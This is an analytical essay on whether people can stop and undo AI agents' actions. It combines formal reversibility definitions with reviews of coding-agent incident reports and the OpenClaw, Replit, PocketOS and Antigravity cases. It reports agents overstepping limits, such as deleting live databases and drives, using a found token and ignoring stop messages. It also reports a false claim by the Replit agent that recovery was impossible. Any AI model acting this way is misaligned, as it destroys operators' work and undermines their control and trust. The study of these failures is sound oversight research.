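Relative reachability averages over every state, including many that nobody cares about. In their research agenda *From Emergence to Reversibility* (November 2026), Han and Boyle ask the narrower question of whether an authorised supervisor can still prevent a specified effect while the system goes on doing useful work.

In one hypothetical example, a group of agents runs a delivery company. Planners issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out vehicles and repair agents keep the communication links working. At first every delivery needs a new route, so the supervisor can close a region by withholding routes into it. Then the checkers start keeping verified routes for reuse, and the repair agents learn to restore broken links. The next time the supervisor closes a region, a checker passes a saved route over a repaired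 link to a dispatcher, which sends vehicles in despite the closure.

The supervisor can still withhold routes, but doing so no longer works. Han and Boyle call this restriction "operable but ineffective". The supervisor has lost control, but a reviewer looking for complaints or overreach would find neither, because no agent has exceeded its role and deliveries have become more efficient.

In slightly simplified notation, Han and Boyle define the set of interventions that would still work as

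$$F_h=\{J\in A_h \;:\; r_h(J)\le\epsilon \ \text{ and }\ w_h(J)\ge u\}$$

Here $h$ is everything that has happened so far, including what the agents remember and which tasks they have delegated. $A_h$ contains the interventions the supervisor has the authority and resources to use. The risk $r_h(J)$ of an intervention $J$ is the worst-case probability that the prohibited effect still happens within a set period, allowing for specified ways the agents might work around $J$. The service $w_h(J)$ is the amount of useful work that continues under $J$. The system counts as reversible while at least one intervention in $A_h$ keeps risk at or below the ceiling $\epsilon$ and service at or above the floor $u$.

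Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intervention qualifies if its risk is at most 1% and it maintains at least 80% of normal deliveries elsewhere. Withholding routes initially qualifies, with a risk of 0.5% and deliveries at 95%. Once the agents reuse old routes, its risk rises to 40% and it no longer qualifies. Shutting everything down removes the risk but also stops all deliveries, so the set of qualifying interventions is empty. The set would still contain one intervention if the supervisor had already installed a gate that blocks any dispatch without a current authorisation for its region, and the gate had a risk of 0.5% and kept deliveries at 90%.

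This approach solves two of the problems with relative reachability, because it specifies whose powers count and can detect a missing safeguard. If the museum treats permanent loss of its catalogue as the prohibited effect, restoring from the backup drops out of the set as soon as the backup is gone, before any disk fails. Making a new backup stays in the set, but it only helps if somebody knows it's needed.

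Han and Boyle address that last condition by distinguishing effective control from justified control. An intervention is effective if it would work in the actual situation, and justified if it would work in every situation that fits the records. If nobody has checked whether the museum's backup exists, the records fit both a museum with a backup and one without, so the curator isn't justified in relying on it. Han and Boyle suggest keeping a "revocability record" that lists each intervention, the effects it blocks, the evidence and assumptions behind it, and the events that should trigger a new check.

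They use "reversible" in an unusual sense, though. An effect is reversible if a supervisor can take away the system's ability to produce it, even if nobody can repair what has already happened. For example, closing a region stops lorries from entering it later but doesn't bring back one that drove in an hour ago.

The test is also all-or-nothing. A supervisor who had three working interventions and lost two would still have a reversible system, even though she has less control. Han and Boyle partly address this by proposing that researchers distinguish between losing one intervention and losing them all. They also point out that whoever sets the risk ceiling and the service floor decides whose risk and whose service count. An operator who sets the floor very high could make every effective stop fail the test. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments.

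### What incident records leave out

An exact calculation of relative reachability needs every possible state and the effect of every action in each state. Krakovna and colleagues say that this isn't tractable beyond the small grid worlds they used, because it involves every pair of states. Twenty files, each either present or absent, give just over a million states and about a trillion pairs. A reviewer can reduce the description to a few facts, as the catalogue example does, but a reviewer who leaves out the backup can't discover that it's missing.

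Calculating the baseline requires a model of events that didn't happen. Rahaman and colleagues object to relative reachability partly because it requires a known causal model. A reviewer can look up when a purge was due to run, but it's much harder to establish whether a colleague would have noticed and cancelled it.

Logs often omit what a reviewer needs to work out who could have reversed an action. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that covers every relevant action but records only that the agent called a tool. It leaves out the tool's arguments and output, the caller's identity and the approval. Such a log might show that the agent used a delete command on Tuesday at 14:06, but not which file it deleted or who approved the deletion.

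Screenshots can mislead too, because a hidden configuration file can change while the screen looks the same. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) note this in *Lost in Recovery*, their study of agents that operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard. They therefore checked each recovery by comparing the screen with the earlier one and by replaying the remaining actions to see whether the task still succeeded. A reviewer could do something similar by running the next routine job after a restore. But the study used only tasks that gave the same result every time, and live business systems are seldom so predictable.

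Even an exact restoration can erase someone else's later work. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had a program edit a file, made a later edit on behalf of someone else, and then restored the whole file from a saved copy. The later edit was lost in all eight tests. Each restoration matched the starting state perfectly, so comparing against that baseline again fails to show the loss. A merge that removed only the program's change preserved the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs.

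Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person concerned must already be able to write it back without help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An ordinary incident report might contain evidence on the first condition but is less likely to contain any on the other two.

If outcomes are uncertain, a reviewer also needs to know how often each one happens. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, give a formula for how far an estimate of these probabilities might be from the truth. Suppose a system has fifty combinations of state and action, each with two possible outcomes. Even with 1,000 logged examples of every combination, the formula leaves each probability uncertain by about six percentage points in either direction,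 at 95% confidence overall, and a single incident provides only one example.

### Use on language-model agents

In 2025 and 2026, several teams applied similar ideas to language-model agents. They usually replaced the full calculation with something easier to obtain, such as an expert's description of each tool or a list of what the agent was allowed to change.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores an action's reversibility from 0 to 1 before the agent takes it. An expert on the tools writes down in advance what would undo each tool's actions. An action with an exact inverse can score up to 1, one whose remedy leaves some loss, such as a cancellation fee, scores less, and an irreversible one scores 0. A sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the system blocks anything below 0.80. If the expert is fully confident in a remedy but judges that it leaves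 30% of the loss in place, the action scores 0.70 and is blocked.

Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer-service tasks. The check raised four models' average reward on airline tasks. Across all three task types, it raised the average reward in only eight of the eighteen combinations of model and task type, and one model's reward on retail tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Kang and colleagues suggest, but have not established, that reversibility may suit some kinds of work better than others. That seems plausible, since customers often want things that nobody can undo. The rewards don't measure how much harm the check prevented.

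Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. A tool's class depends on what a named party can restore. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the original class, and 67 were more severe. The ratings differed partly because of assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders had seen the change. He wasn't an independent reviewer, so the match rate is little evidence of the scheme's accuracy either way, but the differences suggest that the scheme needs clear rules on both points.

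Baheri and Wei come closest to calculating reachability for language-model agents, although they measure how likely an agent is to reach a bad state rather than which good states people can still reach. Engineers choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write files, and use logs to estimate how each action changes them. A filter then blocks actions that would push the risk above a limit. In a simulated file system, seven agents, six of them built on language models, caused no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 runs with the filter on. But the method assumes that engineers know in advance which states are irreversible and that stopping the agent always works, and these are among the first things a reviewer has to find out after an incident.

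Other teams have measured quantities less directly related to the operator's control. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation by replacing the attainable rewards with scores from AI overseers. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures empowerment, the agent's own influence over its environment. Krakovna and colleagues had already warned that empowerment can stay the same when one option replaces another, so it could miss the destruction of something valuable.

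*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) compares each change an agent makes with a list of what the user authorised. Across 2,211 runs of office tasks by eleven models, 15.2% included an unauthorised change. This figure measures overreach. Harm or loss of control could be more common, because an authorised change can also remove a safeguard. The paper also separates changes that stayed inside the workspace from those visible outside it, which occurred in 7.6% of runs. This distinction bears on reversibility, because an operator can usually delete an unwanted calendar entry but can't take back an email that a customer has read.

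## Did anyone notice in time, and did stopping the agent work?

To stop an agent in practice, a person has to notice what it is doing, have time to act, and have a means of stopping it that works and leaves the system in a state they can rely on. The reachability formulas leave out most of these conditions because they assume that everyone follows the best possible policy. Real operators are often in a meeting, looking at another window or typing the wrong word.

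Suppose a museum curator asks an agent to take old photographs off the website, and it starts removing current ones. She can save the rest only if she notices the problem and her stop command reaches the agent before it finishes. She then needs to know which photographs it removed so she can tell what to put back.

We can write the chance of a successful intervention as a product:

$$P=p_{\text{notice}}\times p_{\text{time}}\times p_{\text{stop}}\times p_{\text{state}}$$

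Each factor is the chance that one link in the chain holds, given that the earlier links held. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the curator notices 30% of the time and each of the other links holds 90% of the time. Her chance of success is then about 22%. A perfect stop button would raise it only to 24%, while doubling her chance of noticing would raise it to 44%. Anything that lowers one of these factors weakens her ability to intervene, and so her control, even if the stop button works as well as before.

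What people can know, see, stop and undo depends on more than the model. Wang and colleagues found that it depends on how much an agent completes before involving them again, which someone chooses when setting up the agent.

### Thirty incidents with coding agents

*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) examined these links in public reports about three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Users had posted the reports as issues on GitHub, where developers share code and report faults.

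A first search produced 137 candidates, and Yan read 16 of them closely. A wider search produced 1,161 separate issues, including those 16. A script then ranked the issues by whether they mentioned a consequential action, an expectation about control, and an attempt to intervene or recover. Yan read the 90 highest-ranked issues outside the original 16, for a total of 106 screened. Of these, 28 qualified, and they gave 30 episodes because three people had described separate incidents in the same thread.

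The study included an issue only if it showed what the user wanted, what limits the user expected, and an action or a change in the agent's controls that had real consequences. The issue also had to show either an apparent breach of those limits or a failed attempt to stop the agent or recover. Complaints about prices, slow responses or ordinary coding errors didn't qualify, so the study leaves out many cases in which the user was only displeased.

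The study gives evidence of how control can fail, but its counts describe only these 30 episodes and can't show how often agents fail or which product is safest. Yan deliberately chose well-documented cases, and some share a technical cause. Yan was still finding new kinds of fault in the last batch of issues read. One person did all the coding, with an AI assistant that proposed candidate codes. Yan planned to recode about a fifth of the episodes to check for consistency but didn't.

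### What people expected to hold the agent back

For each episode, Yan identified the boundary that the person relied on when letting the agent continue without asking again, and compared it with what the software enforced. The mismatches fell into four types:

| Type of gap | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear enforcement: the control worked as built, but the person couldn't see what it covered | 17 | Safety rules in a subfolder loaded only when the agent opened files with one particular tool |
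| Unseen capability: the person didn't know that the agent or tool could do something | 5 | A background history feature woke a display 42 times in one night |
| Soft instruction treated as hard: the person relied on a written request as if the software enforced it | 5 | A user asked to see old notes before any deletion, and the agent deleted thousands of current ones |
| Broken hard control: the person understood the control correctly, but it failed | 3 | An agent twice deleted a branch, a separate line of work in a code project, despite active rules against it |

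More reliable controls would have done little to help the 17 people in the first group, because their controls worked as designed. The user with rules in a subfolder had used a documented feature. But the tool also told the agent to prefer shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, and edits made that way never triggered the rules. One such edit put an invisible character into a file. The damage spread to the shared copy of the project and its backups, and the user noticed only days later.

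Classifying the cases is partly a matter of judgement, because a coder has to decide whether the person understood the control, and a second coder might have classified some cases differently. In the case of the deleted notes, a commenter pointed out that the user's unpunctuated request was easy to misread, so Yan treats it as an ambiguous instruction as well as a missing confirmation step. Other people reproduced two of the three broken controls, but the evidence for the third, a schedule limited to 17 runs that apparently ran 116 times, is weaker because it depends on the user's own reading of the logs.

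### When people noticed, and whether they could stop it

In 16 of the 30 episodes, people noticed only after damage had occurred. In nine they noticed during the action, and in five afterwards but before it had further effects. Nobody noticed before the action began.

That zero is partly a result of how Yan selected cases. If someone sees that an agent is about to delete a folder and stops it in time, there is no consequential action to report, so the incident would usually fail the entry test. The figure of 16 has a similar bias, since people have more reason to report damage than a near miss. These numbers don't measure how often people catch a problem early, but they do show that experienced developers sometimes miss one until it is too late.

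Approval prompts give people a chance to notice a problem before the agent acts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that when there are too many prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some changes happen with no prompt at all. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, a user of the code editor Cursor describes a session of about two and a half hours in which the editor removed every change the user hadn't yet committed (saved to the project's history). The agent kept working without those changes.

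Someone may notice an agent's action while it is happening and still have no time to respond. The deletion at the software company PocketOS took nine seconds, so nobody could realistically have interrupted it. Wang and colleagues classify such cases as "no timely intervention".

Even with enough time, intervention often failed. In the 22 of Yan's episodes where someone tried to intervene and the outcome is known, the attempt fully contained the problem in six, partly contained it in eight and didn't contain it in eight. In five other episodes the person didn't try, and in three the outcome is unknown.

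Several attempts failed because they addressed a symptom rather than its cause. One Codex user stopped a stalled process that was shortening the conversation, but the next message started it again. Another pressed "Continue" after a safety block, and the logs contain 15 identical terminations. In a third case, Codex displayed an error for a change that had already gone through, which led the user to try again and duplicate the work.

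### What an action could have led to

Yan recorded realised harm separately from action potential, which is what an action could reasonably have led to when the agent took it. Nine episodes could have caused only a limited, easily reversed local change, and eight could have caused a significant local change. Ten could have affected credentials, outside services or shared code, and three could have affected a live system or been irreversible.

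The deleted branch shows why potential and realised harm need separate codes. Deleting a branch permanently destroys any work that exists only on that computer, so Yan gave the action the second-highest level of potential harm. The user recovered the branch from a copy on a server, so Yan coded the realised harm as material local damage. The copy didn't make the command itself any safer, and the same command could destroy a month's work for a user without one.

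Yan wrote a short description of each action and rated its potential before coding the outcome. Someone who has just recorded that the deleted branch was recovered will be tempted to rate the deletion as harmless, and someone who has just recorded a disaster may think anyone could have foreseen it. Rating the action first reduces both temptations but doesn't remove them, because Yan had already read the reports and knew the outcomes. A review team could do better by having a second person rate each action from only its description and what was known at the time.

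Documented harm in the 30 episodes ranged from none (three episodes) to critical or irreversible (three episodes). Material local damage was the most common level, with 12 episodes. The harm was unknown in three others, which a reviewer shouldn't count as harmless.

Action potential still doesn't measure control. A coder might call the small firm's one-day backup setting an easily reversed local change because anyone can set it back to 30, but that wouldn't restore the older backups. Nobody can unsend an email that a company asked its agent to send, but sending it, like shredding the invoices, doesn't reduce the company's control. A reviewer has to establish both how serious the action could have been and which powers it left people with.

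### Three days without safeguards

In one of Yan's cases, a "demo mode" meant for screen sharing silently disabled a user's hooks and project permissions for three days. A hook is a small program that runs automatically at a set point, for example to check a file before the agent changes it. Project permissions determine what the agent may do in a particular project. The tool's own diagnostic reported no problem during that time.

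These were probably the user's strongest safeguards. In its documentation for Claude Code, which has both features, Anthropic advises using permissions and hooks to block anything that must never happen, because they apply regardless of what the model tries to do, while a written instruction only guides the model.

The user may well have been able to stop the agent by hand during those three days. But without hooks and permissions, which can block an action while nobody is watching, the user had to spot each bad action personally. The safeguards also appeared to be on, so the user had no reason to watch more closely and was less likely to step in.

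Someone who turns on a screen-sharing mode to choose what an audience will see hasn't chosen to give up their safeguards. This was therefore a reduction of control, and it began when the safeguards went off, regardless of what the agent did next.

Until the fault was discovered, the user had no more reason to complain than the firm with one day of backups. The case is public only because someone discovered it and reported it. If the user had left demo mode before discovering the fault, the safeguards might have come back without anyone learning that they had been off. Yan's method can't find such cases, because it relies on someone having noticed something in every episode.

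Finding these faults requires testing the controls, not just reading a list of settings. The Gemini CLI user whose branch disappeared checked the tool's policy list and found 14 active rules, but the tool didn't apply them to shell commands. It would be more informative to ask the agent to do something harmless that a rule forbids, such as deleting an empty test branch, and see whether the software blocks it. The test should go through the same route the agent uses for real work, or it could miss a fault like the one in the subfolder case.

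### The stop that triggered a revert

In another of Yan's cases, a Gemini CLI user saw the agent making edits nobody had asked for and typed "STOP". The agent stopped editing, but then tried to undo its edits without first checking for unsaved work. It ran `git checkout`, a command that can replace files with an earlier saved version. Any unsaved changes the user had made to those files could have been lost too.

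The user noticed, had time to act and got the agent to stop what it was doing, so the first three links in the chain held, but the fourth failed. Before the message, the user had some unwanted edits to review and remove. Afterwards, the user had to work out whether anything else was missing, and the files no longer showed what had been there.

A log that recorded only "user said stop, agent stopped editing" would make the stop look successful, so a reviewer should check every command between the stop message and the end of the run. The agent may have taken "STOP" to mean "put everything back", which would be understandable. Any stop command that the model has to interpret can be misread, whereas a control that ended the run would have left the files alone.

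Something similar happened to a Cursor user who asked for a way to switch off automatic commits. According to *Bug Report*, a post on Cursor's forum, the assistant changed several files without asking for approval. It then tried to undo its edits with the same Git command, which overwrote uncommitted changes in those files. In *Interrupting the agent mid-work automatically reverts all work done so far*, another Cursor user complains that interrupting the agent wiped everything it had done since the last prompt. A reply on the forum called this "a real problem" and suggested making small commits along the way. People who expect to lose work whenever they interrupt an agent will hesitate to do so.

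Sometimes a person can't tell which state is the real one. One Codex user in Yan's study finished some work after an unexpected shutdown. After two more restarts, the newer conversation had vanished and the screen showed an old checkpoint with a "Continue" button. The user didn't press it, because that might have repeated steps that already had real effects.

Yan proposes that an agent confirm that it has stopped, show which actions it completed and which it cancelled, and mark repeated changes so that retrying can't duplicate them. The study doesn't test these proposals, but a reviewer can use them as a checklist. If the records don't distinguish completed actions from cancelled ones, the operator probably couldn't either.

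### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described losing control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can connect to their email and messaging accounts. She ran it on a Mac mini and gave it instructions from her phone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her account and described her screenshot of the conversation.

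Yue had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary to make room. Yue says her instruction was lost in the process. The agent began clearing the inbox. A note in one of its commands described a "nuclear option" for trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep.

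She noticed while it was happening. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. She then ran to the Mac mini, "like I was defusing a bomb", and ended all of the agent's processes there, which stopped it.

Her messages may have failed because the agent's software didn't recognise them as stop commands. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that, before the change, the software recognised only the command "/stop" and six single words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". The word had to be the entire message, so "STOP" would have matched, but "STOP OPENCLAW" or "STOP!" would not. This is an inference, because Yue hasn't said which version she was running, but it fits Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox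 of Meta's AI Alignment director*, which reports that several commenters told her a plain "stop" was built into the software.

If they were right, Yue had a working stop command on her phone but didn't know its exact wording, so it was of very little use in an emergency. A reviewer who asks only whether a stop command existed would miss that she probably couldn't have stopped the agent from where she was.

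Within days, the developers added more stop phrases, and all three of Yue's messages worked as stop commands in version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026). The software still matches whole messages against a list, and "stop deleting my emails" isn't among the English phrases in OpenClaw's *FAQ*. By default, a message that doesn't match goes to the model as guidance for the task in progress. Stopping background processes requires a separate command. The list changes between versions, and the current one no longer includes "wait", so a reviewer needs to check which phrases worked in the version that was running at the time.

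It is less clear what Yue lost. In messages quoted by The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent says it "bulk-trashed and archived" hundreds of emails. Archiving normally takes a message out of the inbox without deleting it, and many email services keep trashed messages for a while. Neither The Daily Star nor Tom's Hardware reports whether she got them back. Incident databases also differ on what happened. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) records that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says it "attempted to delete" them.

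The agent's explanation is poor evidence. When Yue reminded it of her rule and asked whether it remembered, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But she had just restated the rule, so the reply doesn't show that the agent still had the instruction while it was clearing the inbox. The agent also promised that this wouldn't happen again and saved the rule to its memory file. That should help the rule survive the next compaction, but it is still a written instruction that the model might not follow.

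Two weaknesses contributed to the incident. Yue lost some control when compaction removed her instruction and with it the approval step, which would have let her refuse the deletions before they began. The list of stop phrases had been narrow from the start, so the incident revealed that she had never had a better way to stop the agent remotely. Software should enforce the approval rule by blocking deletions until the user agrees, and the stop command should work however a worried person phrases it.

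Public attention is a poor guide to which of the two users lost more control. Yue, who called her incident a "rookie mistake", was the most talked-about person at Meta for one day, according to Fortune (2026), but her struggle with the agent seems to have lasted only minutes. The demo-mode fault is much less vivid, yet that user went without safeguards for three days.

### Agents blocked from authorised actions

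In three of Yan's episodes, the software blocked something the user had clearly authorised. Users of Codex Desktop had given the agent full access to their files and told it never to ask for approval. It still couldn't delete cache folders, which hold temporary files, or single files they had checked and named. The only explanation was "blocked by policy". Because the agent was set never to ask, the users couldn't approve the deletions either. One of them took the application's code apart and found that a hidden saved setting was overriding the visible one.

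Other users have reported similar trouble. In *Codex Browser blocked on Personal Pro*, a user with a personal account and no employer workspace describes being locked out of a browsing feature because the software couldn't verify an "admin-enforced policy". *Codex Desktop Full access enabled* describes new conversations starting with the network disabled even though the user had turned on full access.

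The blocks slowed these people down, and they had good reason to be annoyed. But they could still stop the agent, and could presumably delete a cache folder themselves, so they kept control over what the agent did.

Yan points out that the blocked users and the unprotected ones had the same underlying problem, in that neither could see which control determined the outcome. A user who discovers that "full access" is restricted has reason to wonder whether "read only" actually prevents changes. The block itself is harmless in that respect, but a reviewer should follow it up because it is evidence that the visible settings may be unreliable.

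In the third episode, a user had agreed to let the agent delegate a review, but the software rejected the consent because it arrived through another task's output and not directly from the user. This block had a sensible purpose, since anyone who could insert text into a task's output could otherwise forge an approval. But the refusal gave the user no way to proceed. A prompt asking the user to confirm directly would have kept the protection and let the work continue.

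A block does reduce control if the blocked action was the user's way of intervening or fixing a problem. Suppose the museum's agent has deleted the catalogue, and a hidden policy then stops the curator from restoring it through the only tool she has. She might see the same "blocked by policy" message as the Codex users, but she would have lost the ability to reverse the deletion.

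## Could the result be undone, and by whom?

Whether people can undo what an agent did depends on which copies survive, who can reach them and how quickly. The word "reversible" leaves all of this out. If an agent deletes a museum's photographs, the curator could end up in any of four positions:

- **Reversal by the operator.** She restores the photographs herself, for example from the recycle bin.
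- **Reversal that depends on a supplier.** The company that hosts the museum's website has a copy, but she can't reach it and has to ask.
- **Compensation without restoration.** The hosting company refunds a year's fees, but the photographs are still gone.
- **No remedy.** Nobody has a copy or offers anything in its place.

One incident can involve several of these, because some files may have copies and others may not. Users and suppliers have described three deletions in enough detail to trace what happened to each recovery method.

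### Replit and the rollback that worked

Replit is a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was nine days into building an app on Replit when the agent wiped the app's live database during a freeze on changes. SaaStr says the losses included 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. At the time, Replit used the same database for testing and for the live app.

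Lemkin already had a way to recover the data. Two months earlier, Replit had launched a feature that saved an app's data as well as its code at each checkpoint. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025), written for Neon, the company that supplied the databases, describes how the feature worked. Neon recorded every change and typically kept the history for up to seven days, so Replit could rewind a database to any moment in that period. According to The Stack, Replit also told users in its quick-start guide that a rollback would reverse database changes.

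In posts that appear in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), Lemkin wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July, the day after he announced the deletion, he reported that "the rollback did work", which means the agent had deleted the live data but left the history needed to restore it.

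Accounts differ on who restored the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while Fast Company, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the company had backups and offered a "one-click restore", according to Athrappully (2025), in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Lemkin's posts suggest that he used Replit's rollback feature himself. If so, both accounts are partly right, and the operator reversed the deletion. Masad also promised a refund as compensation.

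How much work Lemkin lost is less clear. heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that he lost about 100 hours of work, but SaaStr gives "100+" hours as the time spent on the app before the deletion. These may be the same hours, in which case the rollback would have restored most of the work. A rollback discards everything done since the checkpoint, so he may still have lost some recent work.

Incident records can omit a recovery. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) cites "permanent data loss" in its AI-generated explanation of the entry's classification. The entry is dated 19 July, the day Lemkin announced that the data was back. Anyone relying on it would count the incident as irreversible, although the operator had probably reversed the loss within a day or so.

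### PocketOS and the copies only Railway could reach

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by its founder, Crane, describes the incident. On Friday 24 April 2026, the Cursor agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with its login credentials. It tried to fix this by using an access token it had found in an unrelated file to delete a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway. The volume held the live database.

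The agent sent the command through Railway's API, the interface that programs use to give the service instructions. PocketOS then had five possible ways to recover, which worked out very differently:

| Way to recover | What happened |
|---|---|
| Undo the deletion within 48 hours | Railway offered this for deletions made in its dashboard, but not for those made through the API |
| Use the backups attached to the volume | Crane believed they were gone; Railway later explained that they only looked unavailable |
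| Use a three-month-old backup | PocketOS restored it, but three months of data were missing |
| Rebuild from payments, calendars and emails | Crane and his customers recreated some bookings by hand |
| Ask Railway to recover the data | Railway did so by Sunday |

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that PocketOS got all its data back and that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer sets up backups. He doesn't specify which copy Railway used to restore the data.

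The two companies also describe the backups differently. Crane cites Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made them "look unavailable" on screen. Crane had no way to tell which was true, so he was right to treat the backups as gone on Saturday.

Crane's and Railway's timings also differ, but they can both be true because Railway's count starts much later. Crane wrote that, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). When Cooper first knew about the deletion is less clear. Crane's post quotes a reply from Cooper to a public message sent within ten minutes of the deletion,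 then complains that Cooper hasn't responded publicly.

Crane could restore the old backup himself, but he needed Railway, the storage supplier, to recover the missing three months. PocketOS had always depended partly on Railway for its storage. The agent's action reduced Crane's control further by removing the recent copies he could have used on his own, even though all the data came back.

Other Railway customers can't count on a recovery like PocketOS's. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked for one after a database command destroyed a business's bookings and financial records. The reply marked as the solution said that Railway has safeguards against the deletion of a whole volume but can't reverse a command run inside a working database unless the customer has backups. In *PostgreSQL Service Crashed and Recent Data Is Missing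 After Restart*, Railway's support bot told another customer that the company had no internal snapshots unless the customer had enabled backups. That is hard to reconcile with Abdelwahab's description of disaster backups for everyone.

### Antigravity and the second drive

In November 2025, a Greek photographer and graphic designer known publicly as Tassos M asked Antigravity, a coding agent Google had launched earlier that month, to build a tool for sorting his images by rating. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* records that the agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\` while trying to clear the project's cache. The command removes a folder and everything inside it, and here the target was his entire D drive.

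`rmdir` bypasses the Recycle Bin, so he lost the easiest way to get the files back. In its explanation, quoted by Tom's Hardware, the agent wrongly attributed this to the `/q` option, which only turns off the confirmation prompt. It gave sounder advice on recovery, suggesting that he stop using the drive and try recovery software or a professional. Deleting a file often leaves its contents on the disk until something overwrites them, so continuing to use the drive can destroy what is left. He tried the recovery program Recuva, but it couldn't retrieve his images, videos or other media.

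PiunikaWeb (2025) describes recovery as impossible, which seems broadly true of the D drive, but also reports that most of his work was backed up on another drive. He could therefore restore most of his work himself, while the files that existed only on the D drive appear to have been unrecoverable. Google said it was investigating, but it presumably had no copy of a private disk, so he couldn't turn to the supplier as Crane did.

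### A false claim that recovery is impossible

Replit's history was intact when the agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. To undo a result, a person needs a method that works and a reason to try it, and the agent's claim took away the reason. If he had believed the agent and given up, he would have lost the data, as he would have if the agent had deleted the history too.

The claim could also have become true, because Neon typically kept only seven days of history. If Lemkin had spent a week retyping the contacts, he might not have learned about the rollback until the eighth day, when the version he needed no longer existed. Even on the fifth day, rolling back would have discarded everything he had typed since the deletion.

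The agent reduced Lemkin's control over his data when it told him that a rollback couldn't work. Reducing control includes weakening someone's means, and a rollback is much less useful to a person who has just been told it can't work. One objection is that the agent only misinformed Lemkin, who could still have restored his data because the documentation was public and he could have asked Replit for help. Masad says he offered help that Friday morning. The objection has some force, and SaaStr's own account says only that the claim "nearly prevented" recovery.

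How much weaker depends on the person. Replit marketed its product to people who couldn't code, many of whom would have had little besides the agent to guide them. An experienced database administrator would probably have checked the claim. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim, so it would probably do him less damage a second time.

The PocketOS case supports this distinction. When Crane asked Cursor's agent for an explanation, it also called its deletion irreversible, and this turned out to be wrong. But Crane had contacted Railway within ten minutes, so the agent's claim doesn't seem to have delayed him. Backups were missing from Railway's screen, which probably misled him more, although no agent wrote that display.

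Lemkin called the Replit agent's claim a lie. Replit attributed it to "hallucination", according to SFist (2025), and TechTarget reports that Masad said the agent lacked the right internal documents. The explanation matters for preventing a repeat, because giving the agent the documents won't help much if it tends to deceive. But Lemkin had the same reason to give up either way, so the explanation doesn't change what happened to his control.

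False reassurance can do similar damage earlier, because people who think their supplier can restore anything have less reason to make their own backups. The Railway customer who lost the bookings complained that the company's post about PocketOS arguably implied more protection than Railway provides.

A reviewer should check any statement about recovery against how the system worked on the day of the incident. Replit's rules have changed since Lemkin's incident. According to Replit's current documentation, a rollback doesn't change the database unless the user selects an extra option, and restoring a live database is a separate procedure. Scheduled backups come only with certain plans, and people with read-only access can't restore anything. It would now be wrong for an agent to say that a simple rollback restores a live database, although something close to that was true for Lemkin.

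### Recovery that costs too much or comes too late

On the Saturday after the PocketOS deletion, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Railway recovered the bookings by Sunday, so the data loss was fully reversible, but the recovery came too late to undo Saturday's disruption.

After PocketOS restored the three-month-old backup as a stopgap, its newest customers were missing from the database but still in the payment system, which went on billing them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks. Railway's full recovery presumably made that easier, but any bookings that firms had entered over the weekend would still have needed merging with the recovered data.

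Delay can cause most of the harm even when no data is lost. In *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one*, siriuswitje (2026) reported in May that Railway's own AI agent had replaced a website's storage with an empty volume. After the site had been down for seven days, a reply confirmed that the data was still there and attributed the database corruption to a platform outage. The reply advised making a backup before attempting a repair, but the customer's cheap plan didn't include backups, and the suggested repair command failed. Whether or not the agent played any part, the customer had no website during a week they had described as critical.

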